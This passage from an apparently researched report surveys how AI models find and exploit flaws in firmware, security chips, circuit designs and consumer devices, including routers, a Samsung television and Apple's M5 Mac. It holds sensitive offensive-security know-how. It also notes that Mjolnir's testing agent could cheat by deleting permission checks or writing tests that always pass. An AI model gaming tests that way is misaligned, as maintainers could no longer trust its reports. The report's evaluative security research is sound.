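The claim is still plausible, because developers have confirmed and fixed flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source programs, including the one in OpenBSD. But smartphones are among the most studied devices in the world, so success with them is weak evidence that the model can find flaws in a hospital pump or a 20-year-old factory controller.

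### The argument from unfamiliar code

Ten days after Anthropic's announcement, the security expert Bruce Schneier posted an essay written with David Lie that doubts how well Mythos Preview would do on such devices. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* gives an argument that runs as follows:

1. Language models perform best on material that resembles their training data, such as the Linux kernel, major browsers and popular open-source projects.
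2. Industrial control systems, medical device firmware and older embedded systems fall outside that data.
3. A model without extra help is therefore probably least able to find or exploit flaws in them.

The essay adds, however, that an attacker who knows one of these fields well could supply the missing knowledge and use the model's reasoning to search for flaws in systems that Anthropic's engineers do not understand well enough to check.

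Some of the evidence fits the claim that models do best on familiar material. Claude Code is a capable programming agent, yet it got a web service running on only about one firmware image in 18. The agents in the study by Bajaj and colleagues did better when they could work from public source code. But these tasks are also hard for other reasons, such as missing hardware and missing names. Conventional tools also work less well on unusual devices. FirmAE, which uses templates and has no training data, did much worse on the large collection of firmware than on its own test set.

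Researchers could isolate the effect of a model's familiarity with a program by planting the same flaws in a famous program and in a private one of similar size, then giving the model only the machine code of each. If the model found many more flaws in the famous program, familiarity would be the likely reason.

A much smaller test used Enhancer, a utility that Mark Russinovich, now chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud business, wrote for the Apple II home computer in 1986. According to AI Productivity's *Microsoft's Azure CTO Fed His 1986 Apple II Code to Claude*, Claude Opus 4.6 decompiled the program's machine code and found a missing error check, which could make the program go wrong without reporting an error. *Ancient Code, Modern Threat* (2026), an AI-written article in The Daily Perspective, presents the result as a warning about billions of microcontrollers with old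 firmware that nobody has audited.

The example cannot support such a broad conclusion. The program was tiny, and the Apple II's processor is one of the best documented ever made, so the material may have been familiar to Claude despite its age. Claude may also have had more than machine code to work with. McBeth (2026), in *The Forgotten Code That's About to Expose Everything*, says Russinovich gave it a 1986 magazine article, which might have explained what the program was meant to do. A missing error check in a home programming aid is also very different from a flaw that an attacker could use. The example does show that a model can make sense of machine code for a processor that fell out of common use decades ago.

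A hobbyist's tape drive is more like the devices in Schneier and Lie's argument. In *Reading unreadable tapes*, Brant describes copying the program from a chip in an old drive and having Claude analyze it. Claude found a diagnostic mode that lets a connected computer run its own code on the drive. Probably few people have studied that program, so this result is evidence against the idea that models can't analyze obscure firmware. But it is a single success, and a feature the maker built in is probably easier to find than a bug such as a miscalculated length.

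The claim that device firmware is unfamiliar to AI models is only partly true. Home routers nearly always run Linux, and makers of smaller devices also reuse public network and Bluetooth software. A model has probably seen the source code of many of these components in training, even if it has never seen the finished product. The makers' own programs are less familiar, as are the controllers and medical devices that Schneier and Lie have in mind. FirmAgent and FirmPilot were both designed for Linux-based devices, so their results do not test this part of the argument.

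Even if both premises are true, models might still find more flaws in obscure firmware than in famous software, because the firmware may have more easily found flaws. A commenter on the essay raised this objection, asking whether anyone needs a model as strong as Mythos to find flaws in industrial and medical software, which experience has shown to be very insecure. FirmAgent's results suggest the same for consumer devices, where it found an average of 10 previously unknown flaws per firmware image. By contrast, most of Mythos Preview's runs on OpenBSD found nothing new.

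The evidence supports the qualification about expert attackers more firmly than the argument itself. Bajaj and colleagues told their agents where to start and when to run a test, and got worse results without that guidance. An expert does not have to be present for every search. FirmPilot's designers built their knowledge of how firmware starts into the system, which then handled thousands of images that they could never have repaired by hand. A specialist in medical pumps or factory controllers could do the same for those devices, and less skilled people could then use the resulting system.

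Schneier and Lie therefore want Anthropic to give academic researchers and specialists in such devices structured access to its strongest models. At the time, the company had limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and other large suppliers. Those companies can search their own products but may not know enough to guide a model through a pacemaker or a water plant's controller.

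## Finding flaws in security chips and circuit designs

Unlike outsiders, the designers of a security chip can give a model the chip's source code and tell it what the chip should prevent. They also have a strong reason to look for flaws early, because some can't be fixed once the chip has been made.

### What a root of trust does

Secure boot starts in the root of trust, which is a chip or part of a chip. When the power comes on, it runs a short program from its boot ROM, memory that cannot be changed after manufacture. The program checks the digital signature on the next piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. That firmware checks the next program in the same way, and so on up to the operating system.

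The root of trust also proves to other machines which firmware the device is running, a process called attestation. During start-up, the chip computes a fingerprint of each program and combines it with its own secret to produce a signing key. If somebody has altered the firmware, the key will be different, so a data center's control system can detect the wrong signature and reject that server.

An attacker who gets past these checks can run altered firmware underneath the operating system, and reinstalling the operating system will not remove it. The maker can release an update to fix some of the flaws that allow this, because only the first program is in the boot ROM. But a flaw in the boot ROM, or in the RTL code from which the factory made the circuit, stays in every chip of that design. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) points to known cases in Apple devices and the Nintendo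 Switch. Before manufacture, the designers might have fixed the same flaw by changing a few lines and running another round of tests.

Most commercial chip designs are secret, so published research focuses on a few open projects. Caliptra is a root of trust for data center chips, and OpenTitan is a separate security chip used in Google's Chromebooks. OpenPRoT is firmware for chips that check a server's other components before letting them start.

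### Flaws that look like working code

The EDK II flaw was a memory error, which would be a mistake in any program. Many flaws in a root of trust instead break a rule specific to that project. The Caliptra root of trust, for example, receives commands from other parts of a data center chip and gives some of these callers more privileges than others. According to a July 2026 advisory, its firmware accepted certain commands without checking the caller's privileges or the memory address the caller supplied. An untrusted caller could use these commands to disable the root of trust or access memory that should have been off limits.

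That code doesn't crash or overrun its memory, so a reader who doesn't know which callers Caliptra trusts would see only a working command. MacDonald and colleagues studied 34 known flaws in Caliptra's firmware. Fifteen involved a missing or faulty check of permission, identity or a signature, or a gap between checking data and using it.

A model may also misjudge deliberate safeguards against fault injection, in which an attacker physically disturbs a chip so that it skips a step or misreads a value. To guard against this, OpenTitan's firmware checks some values twice in a row. It also represents "yes" and "no" with longer patterns instead of 1 and 0, so that one flipped bit cannot turn a refusal into permission. A model that does not know why the second check exists may report it as a mistake, and may overlook a place where a second check is missing.

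These flaws are also hard to test for. A fuzzer that detects only crashes will miss a command that runs for an unauthorized caller, so the tester has to write down who may run the command and check whether the firmware enforces that rule. A tester without the chip also needs a software model of the hardware or a simulation of the circuit.

### From project summary to final review

Mjolnir, the system that MacDonald and colleagues published in November 2026, gives its agents the project's own rules. Each project supplies a threat model of at most 90 lines, which lists what the chip protects, whom it trusts and which attacks its designers expect. The agents, which all use the same language model during a run, then work through six stages:

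1. **Project summary.** One agent reads the documentation and code. It summarizes the start-up stages, the trust rules and the safeguards that could pass for mistakes, and it answers other agents' questions later.
2. **File-by-file audit.** A separate agent reads each source file, looks up related code elsewhere and reports suspected flaws.
3. **Removal of duplicates.** Another agent merges reports that have the same cause.
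4. **Skeptical review.** A reviewing agent tries to reject each report. It has to assume that any code it cannot find is safe, and it may call a flaw exploitable only if it can support every step from the source code.
5. **Proof-of-concept test.** For each surviving report, an agent writes a test that should trigger the flaw and runs it with the project's own testing tools.
6. **Final review.** The reviewing agent examines the test, its output and every change that the testing agent made.

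An agent can cheat in the fifth stage. Suppose the reported flaw is that an untrusted caller can use a restricted command. A valid test sends the command as an untrusted caller and shows that the firmware runs it. An agent could get the same result by first deleting the permission check, or by testing a stand-in for the firmware that accepts the command from any caller. It could also write a test that passes regardless of what the firmware does.

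An ordinary program guards against the first trick. It compares the project before and after the test, and marks the proof as unverified unless the agent ran a test and changed only test code. The final review has to catch the other two. The program can miss a change to the real firmware if a test is in the same file, and the reviewer is a language model that can also make mistakes. MacDonald and colleagues did not inspect every proof by hand, so they treat a successful test as evidence for the project's maintainers to consider.

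After a failed test, Mjolnir rejects a report only if the test reveals a safeguard that blocks the attack. Without this rule, it would reject every report of a missing defense against fault injection, because its tests cannot imitate a physical disturbance. It leaves such reports open as unverified.

### Precision on Caliptra's firmware

The most detailed test used Caliptra's runtime firmware, the 12,500 lines of code that handle commands after start-up. MacDonald and colleagues ran Mjolnir three times with each of three models. For comparison, they gave a single agent a general request to find security flaws, either in the whole directory or one file at a time, with or without the threat model. Caliptra maintainers then labeled reports as real or false without knowing which system or model had produced them.

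| System and model | Reports per run | Real, of those labeled | Precision | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mjolnir, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 | 24 of 24 | 100% | $180 |
| Mjolnir, Gemini 4 Argon | 22.7 | 10 of 12 | 83.3% | $31 |
| Mjolnir, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 100% | $8 |
| Single agent, whole directory, Flash | 4.7 | 11 of 14 | 78.6% | $4 |
| Single agent, whole directory, no threat model, Flash | 5 | 10 of 15 | 66.7% | $4 |
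| Single agent, file by file, Flash | 33 | 9 of 12 | 75% | $5 |
| Single agent, file by file, no threat model, Flash | 26.3 | 9 of 12 | 75% | $4 |

Much of Mjolnir's advantage comes from the project's own rules. Its precision with Flash fell to 76 percent without the threat model and to 80 percent without the agent that writes the summary and answers questions. Some of the new false alarms were documented trust rules that Mjolnir misreported as ways around authentication.

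The table also shows that this precision is expensive. If three quarters of the file-by-file agent's 33 reports were real, it produced about 25 real reports per run for $5, while Mjolnir with Flash produced 8 for $180. That estimate rests on only 12 labeled reports, and the file-by-file agent did not merge duplicates, so the 25 could describe far fewer flaws. A project with plenty of expert time might still reasonably choose the cheaper agent and sort out the false alarms itself, while Mjolnir suits a project whose maintainers have little time for checking.

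### Half or more of the known flaws missed

To measure recall, MacDonald and colleagues needed real flaws that the models could not have read about in training. They took a March 2026 release of Caliptra's core firmware and listed 34 flaws that developers had fixed after both Gemini models' stated training cutoff, which was also in March. The search covered 37,000 lines of code, including the boot ROM's.

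| System and model | Known flaws found | Recall | Known flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mjolnir, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 of 34 | 29% | 24 |
| Best single agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7 of 34 | 21% | 27 |
| Mjolnir, Gemini 4 Argon | 17 of 34 | 50% | 17 |
| Best single agent, Gemini 4 Argon | 12 of 34 | 35% | 22 |

With Flash, Mjolnir had 100 percent precision (24/24) in one test and 29 percent recall (10/34) in another that covered more code. A maintainer who acted on every report would have wasted no time on false alarms but would have left about seven in ten of the known flaws in the firmware. This combination makes sense because a system that reports only flaws it can support with a convincing argument will make few false reports but miss many real flaws.

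The reviewing agent's skepticism led it to dismiss real flaws. With Flash, the file-by-file audit found 18 of the 34 known flaws, a recall of 53 percent before review. The reviews then wrongly dismissed 8 of them, including a published flaw that offered a way to bypass secure boot. With Argon, the audit found 19 and the reviews dismissed only 2. The two models were therefore about equally good at finding the flaws, and most of the difference in their final scores came from the reviews. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was even stricter on the runtime firmware, where its first review removed 97 percent of the reports.

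Mjolnir did best on the most serious flaws. Five of the 34 had CVE numbers, and it found four of them with Flash and all five with Argon. This result slightly overstates its performance, because an early prototype of Mjolnir had originally discovered one of the five, the flaw involving untrusted callers described above. Maintainers had fixed another 22 flaws without a CVE number, and Mjolnir found 6 of these with Flash and 12 with Argon. Both models missed the other ten, mostly because recognizing them required an outside standard or knowledge of how the hardware behaves across restarts. The remaining seven flaws were missing safeguards, such as erasing a secret after use, and neither model's final reports included any of them.

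Repeating the search turns up more issues. In five runs with Flash on the runtime firmware, Mjolnir reported 25 distinct issues, matched by their location in the code. Only 3 appeared in every run, and 16 appeared in just one. A project that stopped after a single run would have missed many of these issues, though each extra run costs $180.

### Sixty-four confirmed findings

Maintainers confirmed 64 of Mjolnir's findings as previously unknown flaws, 37 from the runtime firmware and 27 from single scans of five other parts of Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. The number of separate flaws is smaller, because MacDonald and colleagues did not remove repeats across runs on the runtime firmware. By their approximate matching, Flash's 24 confirmed findings in that firmware describe 16 issues, which reduces the total to 56. The three models also found some of the same flaws, which reduces it further.

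Only 5 of the 64 findings were in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes a chip's circuits. They came from a scan of the 23,500 lines that connect the parts of OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip, and Mjolnir reproduced all five in simulations of individual circuit modules. That is a good result, but nobody knows how many flaws the code contains, so we can't tell how many the scan missed.

Mjolnir never tested a physical chip, so it risked reporting flaws that the real hardware prevents. In one false alarm, a test on Caliptra firmware gained access that the circuit in the real design blocks, because the test used a software stand-in for the hardware. On the five-level scale introduced earlier, the 64 findings are confirmed flaws, many with a proof of concept, and none is an exploit that took over a device. Outsiders cannot yet examine them because the researchers are withholding identifying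 details while the projects prepare fixes.

The count also depends on a broad definition of a flaw. MacDonald and colleagues include any missing safeguard that a project's threat model requires, even if an attacker would need another weakness or physical access to benefit. The maintainers disagreed about this. Three of them, from two organizations, labeled the runtime firmware reports. One labeled all 138 in the sample, another labeled 56 of those, and the third labeled 9 of the 56. On those 56 reports, the maintainers agreed only 51 percent of the time, which is no better than chance by the statistical measure the researchers used.

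The first maintainer considered 41 of those 56 reports real (73 percent). The second, who gave more weight to whether an attacker could use the flaw on its own, accepted only 24 (43 percent). These reports came from several systems, so neither figure is Mjolnir's precision, but the gap shows how much the standard matters. The researchers settled the 26 disputed cases themselves and judged 20 of them real. Six of the 24 correct findings from Mjolnir with Flash depend on those decisions. If all disputed reports were excluded, Mjolnir with Flash would have 18 findings, still all correct, and the best single agent's precision would rise to 82 percent.

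Four of the paper's five authors did the work while at Google, which helped start Caliptra and OpenTitan and sells the Gemini models. One lists Caliptra as an affiliation. These ties probably helped them write good threat models and get experts to label reports, so outsiders without that access might get weaker results. An independent group should repeat the adjudication before anyone relies on the 100 percent figure.

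Three root-of-trust projects already use Mjolnir to check proposed code changes, and it scanned more than 800 changes in four months. Finding flaws in boot ROM and RTL is most useful at this stage, because the designers can still fix them.

### Planted flaws in circuit designs

Other studies of RTL mostly use flaws that researchers planted in a sound design. RTL describes how signals in a circuit change with each tick of its clock, and many parts of the circuit work at the same time. A flaw might leave a secret key in memory that another part of the chip can later read, or let an outsider use a debugging port.

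Planted flaws make recall easy to measure, but a model may find the change without understanding why it is dangerous. Rostami, Singh and colleagues investigated this in *AttackonCTF* (2026). They used OpenTitan-based chips containing 50 planted flaws from three HackTheSilicon contests, in which contestants look for flaws that the organizers have planted in open designs. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

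The models found 83 percent of the flaws when given only the differences between the original and altered code, and 75 to 77 percent when given the altered code and a way to search the original project. The researchers then rewrote parts of the code without changing what the circuit did, for example by renaming signals and rearranging logic, and used a conventional tool to prove that the two versions were equivalent. After the fullest rewriting, the models found 54 percent of the flaws from the differences and 49 percent with the search system. Precision, the share of reported flaws that were real, fell much further, from just under 70 percent to about 15 percent. At those rates, a model that found 27 of the 50 flaws would produce about 175 reports, nearly 150 of them false.

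Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models had been comparing versions instead of reasoning about security. The results show that a model can score high on a contest chip by comparing versions, which a company cannot do with a new design that has no clean version. The results do not show that the models cannot reason about circuits, because a model that receives only a list of differences will do worse when somebody adds hundreds of harmless ones. The rewriting also deliberately scattered clues about security, which would hinder human readers too, and the study did not measure how well people did on the rewritten code. Some of the study's authors organize the contest, so they know its weaknesses well and have an interest in protecting it.

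Newer models still have trouble locating planted flaws. *SecRTL-Bench* (Peng, Guo et al., 2026) used agents to plant 413 flaws in 270 circuit designs from eight open projects, including Caliptra and OpenTitan. Each flaw had to make the altered design break, in simulation, a security rule that the original obeyed. The benchmark tested nine models on detecting whether a design was flawed, identifying the type of flaw, marking the faulty lines and repairing them.

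Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest detection rate, 90.9 percent, when it could consult a catalog of hardware weaknesses. But it scored under 5 out of 100 for locating the flawed lines, a measure that combines precision and recall, and it repaired only 26 percent of the flaws. Gemini 4 Argon detected 74 percent, scored 51 for location, repaired 71 percent, and had the best overall score, 59.83 out of 100. A high detection rate means little by itself, because a model that called every design flawed would detect all 413 flawed ones. The researchers also ran the models on the original designs but did not report a separate false alarm rate.

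In a further test, the researchers told the models that a flaw was present and asked only where it was. Adding the design's security requirements raised the location scores by an average of 11 points, while naming the exact type of flaw added almost nothing. The models benefited more from knowing what a particular design should protect than from general security knowledge, which is consistent with Mjolnir's loss of precision without a threat model. When the researchers also supplied the faulty lines, Argon repaired 98 percent of the flaws, so its main difficulty was finding them.

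Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Peng and colleagues made 331 of the 413 flaws by changing a single line, and because the original designs are public, a model may remember the original line and notice the change. A real flaw may have been in the design from the beginning, or may be a check that nobody wrote, so there is no change to notice. Mjolnir's five findings in Earl Grey were not planted, but they are too few to show how well models search circuits in general.

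Conventional chip-design tools can do some of the checking. In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026), researchers had GPT-4o, a much older model, suggest possible flaws and write a precise rule for each, such as that a locked setting must never change. Conventional tools then tested whether the circuit met each rule. A mistaken suspicion does less harm this way because the tools can rule it out, but a badly written rule can still make a flawed circuit look safe.

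Engineers also use models to write RTL, which can introduce new flaws. *HardSecBench* (2026) tested models on 924 tasks in writing circuit code and firmware, and found that their code often worked but had security risks, which functional tests alone would miss. Peng and colleagues saw the same problem in repairs, where all nine models produced more fixes that kept the circuit working than fixes that removed the flaw.

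### The 2026 silicon red-teaming challenge

At the 2025 Hack@DAC contest, where teams have two days to find flaws planted in a chip design, students from UC Davis used a partly automated AI system to find and confirm them. People worked with the AI, so the contest did not measure what the AI could have done alone, though other contests could.

A challenge at the Design Automation Conference (DAC) in Long Beach on 26 July 2026 put more emphasis on autonomy. According to SETH Lab's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* (2026), teams had to build agents that could attack chip designs before manufacture. The tasks were to find security flaws, insert hidden malicious circuits, and defeat attempts to disguise a design once it had been turned into a network of logic gates. The organizers, two of whom also worked on the study of contest chips by Rostami and colleagues,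 planned to grade how often the attacks succeeded, how little human help the agents needed, and how well they handled different designs.

The organizers' page still listed no scores or winners in late August, and no results appear to have become public since. Even if a ranking were published, the winning team's agent might not be the one that broke the most designs, because teams were also graded on originality and the quality of a live display of their agent's work.

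## Taking control of real consumer devices

Most of the results so far stop at a confirmed flaw or a proof of concept. To take control of a device, an attacker has to turn the flaw into an exploit, and until recently most AI models failed at this. All the models Forescout tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, could complete basic research on flaws, but only half could write a working exploit on their own. A year earlier, 55 percent of models had failed the research tasks and 93 percent the exploit tasks.

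### Why a known flaw is not yet an exploit

Almost any overlong device name can crash the imaginary router's settings page. To take control, an attacker needs the extra characters to overwrite something in neighboring memory that the program will later act on, such as a record of which instruction to run next. The characters must also form a value that sends the program where the attacker wants.

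Modern computers and phones have protections that make this harder:

- **Stack canaries** are secret values that sit beside important data in memory. The program checks the canary before it uses the data and stops if the value has changed.
- **Address randomization** loads a program at a different place in memory each time it starts. An attacker who can redirect the program doesn't know where to send it, and usually has to make it reveal an address first.
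- **Sandboxes** limit what a program can reach, so an attacker who takes over a browser needs another exploit to control the rest of the system.
- **Memory tagging** uses the processor to label each block of memory and each reference to it. If the labels don't match, the processor stops the program.

### How often agents get past these protections

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 898 real flaws in ordinary software: 520 from open-source programs, 185 from Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 from the Linux kernel. None of the tests involved a consumer device. Each agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, then had two hours to run code that the system should have blocked. The researchers first turned off the main protections, then repeated the successful attempts with the protections on.

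| Model | Exploits with protections off | Exploits with protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

The protections stopped 71 percent of Mythos Preview's exploits and every exploit from the four weakest models. A device without them might therefore be vulnerable to a model that would fail against an up-to-date computer.

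These scores probably understate what the models can do. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours per flaw, with protections off, it produced 204 exploits and was still making progress at the end. GPT-5.5 took control in 210 cases, but 90 didn't count because it used a different flaw from the one it was given, a difference that would not matter to an attacker. Some of the 898 flaws may also be impossible to exploit. However, the researchers had special access to models without the usual safety filters. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward an exploit.

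Address randomization is a particular problem for agents. *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?* (Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama, 2026) gave two agents 28 puzzles from recent hacking contests and recorded how far each agent got.

| Stage reached | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw | 27 | 26 |
| Triggered it | 26 | 26 |
| Learned a randomized address | 15 | 18 |
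| Solved the puzzle | 11 | 16 |

The agents often tried to use the flaw to take full control immediately, then discovered that they needed an address and had to redesign the exploit. In other cases, triggering the flaw damaged memory that later steps relied on. The agents did not recognize the cause and kept repeating the failed approach.

When Fujiwara and colleagues doubled the time limit from one hour to two in a follow-up test, Claude Code's total rose from 11 to 16 and Codex's from 16 to 23. Randomization therefore delayed the agents on many of these puzzles rather than stopping them, though the researchers conclude that it remains an effective barrier even when agents have more time. The puzzles are much smaller than real products, where finding the flaw could itself be difficult.

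More recent results suggest that exploiting known Linux flaws is becoming routine. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026), OpenAI's system reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, or 55 percent. Each exploit lets someone with limited access to a machine take full control of its operating system. The work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploit. In *ExploitGym*, published six months earlier, the best model exploited 11 percent of the Linux kernel flaws with protections off. The difference is large, although the percentages are not directly comparable because the two projects used different flaws and budgets.

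Many home devices also run Linux, but Wang and colleagues point out that a change in the kernel's version or settings can require a different exploit. An attacker therefore could not simply copy these 948 exploits onto routers and televisions.

### Five devices on one desk

Devices with weak protections should be easier to take over, but agents may struggle because they often lack source code and a test system they can reset at will. *ExploitGym* supplied both. The evidence on this comes from individual cases rather than controlled comparisons.

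In the August 2026 blog post *Everything I own, owned*, a security professional described using Claude Opus 5 to examine five devices attached to a computer or home network. The post lists how long Claude spent on each device and how many messages the author typed. Claude had the manufacturers' firmware and update tools, and could communicate with the devices.

| Device | Claude's working time | Author's messages | Result |
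|---|---|---|---|
| Insta360 webcam | 3.7 hours | 33 | Altered firmware that keeps the activity light off during recording |
| Asus monitor | 1.2 hours | 13 | A planned firmware change, which the author did not install |
| Shure microphone | 4.2 hours | 32 | Access to hidden commands, including control of the mute light |
| Elgato video capture adapter | 1.5 hours | 10 | A working tool for installing firmware |
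| Elgato desk light | 2.4 hours | 10 | Altered firmware installed despite a signature check |

Four of the devices had no meaningful protection against altered firmware. Anyone who can install their own firmware controls the device, so Claude did not need to get past canaries or randomized addresses. The results are therefore weak evidence about Claude's skill with memory exploits, but good evidence that some devices can be taken over without them.

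The desk light was better protected because it accepted only updates digitally signed by the manufacturer. But it checked the signature only during an update and had no secure boot to check the firmware again at start-up. Claude found a flaw that let anyone on the same Wi-Fi network disable the signature check. The author confirmed this by installing firmware that changed the light's name.

Claude worked on the video adapter overnight without supervision, but the author still chose the devices, set the goals and knew which results mattered. An engineer who spoke at the OrangeCon security conference in June was less optimistic about such a simple setup. In the abstract for the talk, *0days on a Shoestring* (2026), the engineer warns that pointing Claude at a network device and asking for new flaws will probably give poor results. The engineer instead spent a few months building a semi-autonomous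 system to attack consumer electronics.

### From a television's browser to full control

In April 2026, Calif, a security research company, partnered with OpenAI on a harder task. Its researchers asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to take full control of a Samsung television. *Codex Hacked a Samsung TV* (Phan, 2026) describes the experiment but does not name the model Codex used.

Codex did not begin as an outsider. The researchers had already broken into the television's web browser and could run code with the browser's limited permissions. They also supplied:

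- source code that matched the television's firmware, including the drivers
- a separate computer on which Codex could build programs and send commands to the television
- a way to run those programs despite Samsung's block on unsigned software
- facts about the television, such as its kernel version and the drivers it had loaded

Codex then chose a group of drivers for hardware made by the chip company Novatek. It found in the source code that one driver gave ordinary programs access to memory that only the kernel should control. It wrote test programs to confirm the flaw on the television before attempting anything riskier. It decided how to turn this access into full control, wrote the exploit and ran it successfully.

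Phan emphasizes that nobody told Codex which driver to examine or how to exploit it. However, the researchers' first request narrowed the search considerably by telling it to look for either a driver flaw or a publicly known flaw.

Codex also needed corrections. The researchers questioned an error in its code, reminded it which machine was the television, and told it to run a test itself instead of asking them to. Phan writes that without this steering, Codex would have gone off track. Codex also froze the television.

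The television's flaw was unusually convenient for an attacker because the driver gave direct access to memory, so canaries and address randomization offered little defense. In the imaginary router, the attacker has to corrupt memory indirectly and hope that the program then does something useful. The more relevant protection on the television was Samsung's block on unsigned programs, and people had given Codex a way around it.

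The flaw may also have been old. An unnamed reader commented under Calif's post that it was fixed in 2020 and that an update was still available. The commenter gave no evidence, and Phan's account includes no CVE number or firmware date. The television's Linux version dates from 2015, which is consistent with the comment but doesn't confirm it, because manufacturers often ship old kernels. If the commenter is right, Codex rediscovered a flaw in an outdated television, and owners who had installed the update were safe from it. Codex would still have had to find the flaw in the code and write the exploit.

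Phan said the next step was to let AI carry out the whole attack, including the initial break-in. As of 29 October 2026, Calif's list of published research included no such attempt on the television.

### A Wi-Fi flaw in many brands of router

The security researcher Quentin Kaiser took over routers without any prior access to them. His *One Parser, Two Bugs, Many Routers* (2026) describes a flaw in the Wi-Fi software in Broadcom's development kits. The flaw is in the code that handles WPS, a feature that lets people connect a new device without typing the Wi-Fi password. An attacker within radio range can use the flaw to run code on the router without knowing the password.

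Kaiser showed that the flaw was exploitable on equipment from three of four Belgian internet providers. In one demonstration, Kaiser used the exploit to retrieve an Orange router's Wi-Fi password, then joined the network with it. In another, Kaiser used it to take remote control of a Proximus router. The affected equipment includes Linux devices and cable modems that run eCos, a small operating system. On eCos, programs share one memory space with the operating system, so an attacker who takes over one part can usually control the rest.

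The faulty code dates from 2010 or earlier. Broadcom told Kaiser it had known about the flaw since 2018, so this was a rediscovery, although most router owners would have had no way to know about the flaw.

Kaiser estimates that the research took less than a week with frontier models and would have taken months without AI. If "months" means at least two, the work went more than eight times as fast. Kaiser is a specialist estimating their own working time, so the estimate is more informed than an outsider's guess. But Kaiser did not repeat the project without AI, and people can easily misjudge how long work would have taken.

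Kaiser attributes the discovery to research with AI agents. An earlier experiment shows more clearly how Kaiser and an agent divided such work. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, summarized it in July, two days after Kaiser first reported the Wi-Fi flaw to Broadcom. The experiment may have been part of the same project, since it involved a Netgear cable modem and the flaw affected two Netgear modems, among other devices.

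Kaiser first got access to the modem's hardware, connected the agent to a decompiler, set up debugging tools and wrote guidance about the device. The agent then analyzed the firmware, found flaws and wrote exploits that worked on the running modem. According to PentesterLab, agents are especially useful for the repetitive work that makes device research slow, such as restarting the device, reconnecting tools and collecting logs after every change. An agent can do this for hours while the researcher works on something else.

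If Kaiser already had the equipment and tools ready, the week covers only the part of the work that AI speeds up most. A researcher starting with an unfamiliar device might save much less time overall.

### Apple's memory protection

Apple's recent laptops show how AI performs against some of the strongest protections in consumer products, although a MacBook is not an embedded system. The M5 chip supports Memory Integrity Enforcement, which combines memory tagging with other defenses and took Apple five years to develop.

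In May 2026 Calif announced the first public exploit of its kind to work on an M5 Mac with Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) enabled in the kernel. It starts from an ordinary user account and gains full control of the operating system. Bruce Dang found the two flaws on 25 April with help from Mythos Preview, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. Blazakis, Dang and Maine confirmed in July that Apple had fixed both flaws in macOS 26.6 (*Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge*, 2026).

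Calif says Mythos Preview found the flaws quickly because they belonged to familiar types, and that it helped throughout exploit development. Getting past the new protection required human expertise. The team included several specialists, so the result does not show that the model could have done this alone. Calif does not estimate how long the same specialists would have needed without the model.

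After publishing the details of the flaws, Calif challenged others to build their own exploit. *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) describes an attempt by an agent running on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. The agent wrote the account. Suiche left the technical choices to the agent, but reviewed its progress and told it when an approach looked like a dead end.

After 43 hours of active work over five days, the agent could change some of the kernel's memory and read small parts of it, but it had not gained full control. Its main obstacle was address randomization, which had also hindered Claude Code and Codex in many of the contest puzzles. The agent needed the location of one item in memory and could find it only on the rare occasions when the system revealed enough information.

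Kimi K3's attempt is not directly comparable with the work of Calif's team. The agent started with both flaws already identified, while the team had to discover them. However, the agent worked mainly in a virtual machine, where, by its own account, the missing address was harder to find than on a physical Mac. In this attempt, having the flaws identified in advance was not enough for the agent to succeed.

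### Comparing autonomy and uplift

| Case | Main human contribution | Main AI contribution | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five desk devices | Goals and follow-up requests | Firmware analysis, tools and altered firmware | 13 hours of AI work |
| Samsung television | Initial break-in, setup and corrections | Finding the driver flaw and writing the exploit | Not given |
| Broadcom Wi-Fi | Expert direction; exact division unclear | Help with discovery and other research | Less than a week |
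| Apple M5 | Finding a way past the new protection | Help with finding flaws and building the exploit | About a week |

The models worked most independently on the least protected devices. Claude needed ten messages for the video adapter, which had no protection against altered firmware, while the Apple exploit took a team of specialists. This fits the *ExploitGym* results, but the cases differ in too many other ways to prove that protections caused the difference. For example, Claude Opus 5 worked on the desk devices about four months after the television experiment, and the goals were different.

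The evidence for uplift is weaker. Only Kaiser estimated how long the work would have taken without AI, and that estimate covers one project. The television experiment shows that Codex could do a substantial part of an expert's job, but Phan does not report how long the researchers spent on setup and corrections, so it is unclear whether Codex saved time.

The people in all four cases were also experienced enough to recognize when a model was wrong, decide which result to pursue and prepare a device for testing. Forescout argues that exploitation is now accessible to inexperienced attackers because the best models no longer need complex prompts. That is plausible for devices like the video adapter, where Claude needed little help. But a beginner would also have had to supply the initial break-in for the television and the way past Apple's protection for the M5 Mac, neither of which the models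 had done alone.

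## Attacks that require physical access

Most of the attacks described so far reach a device through a network, a cable or an update file. Others begin with somebody opening the case, and they fall into three kinds:

- **Debug port attacks** use a connection on the circuit board through which engineers inspect and control the processor during development. If the maker leaves it enabled in the finished product, anyone who connects to it may be able to copy the firmware or change what the device does.
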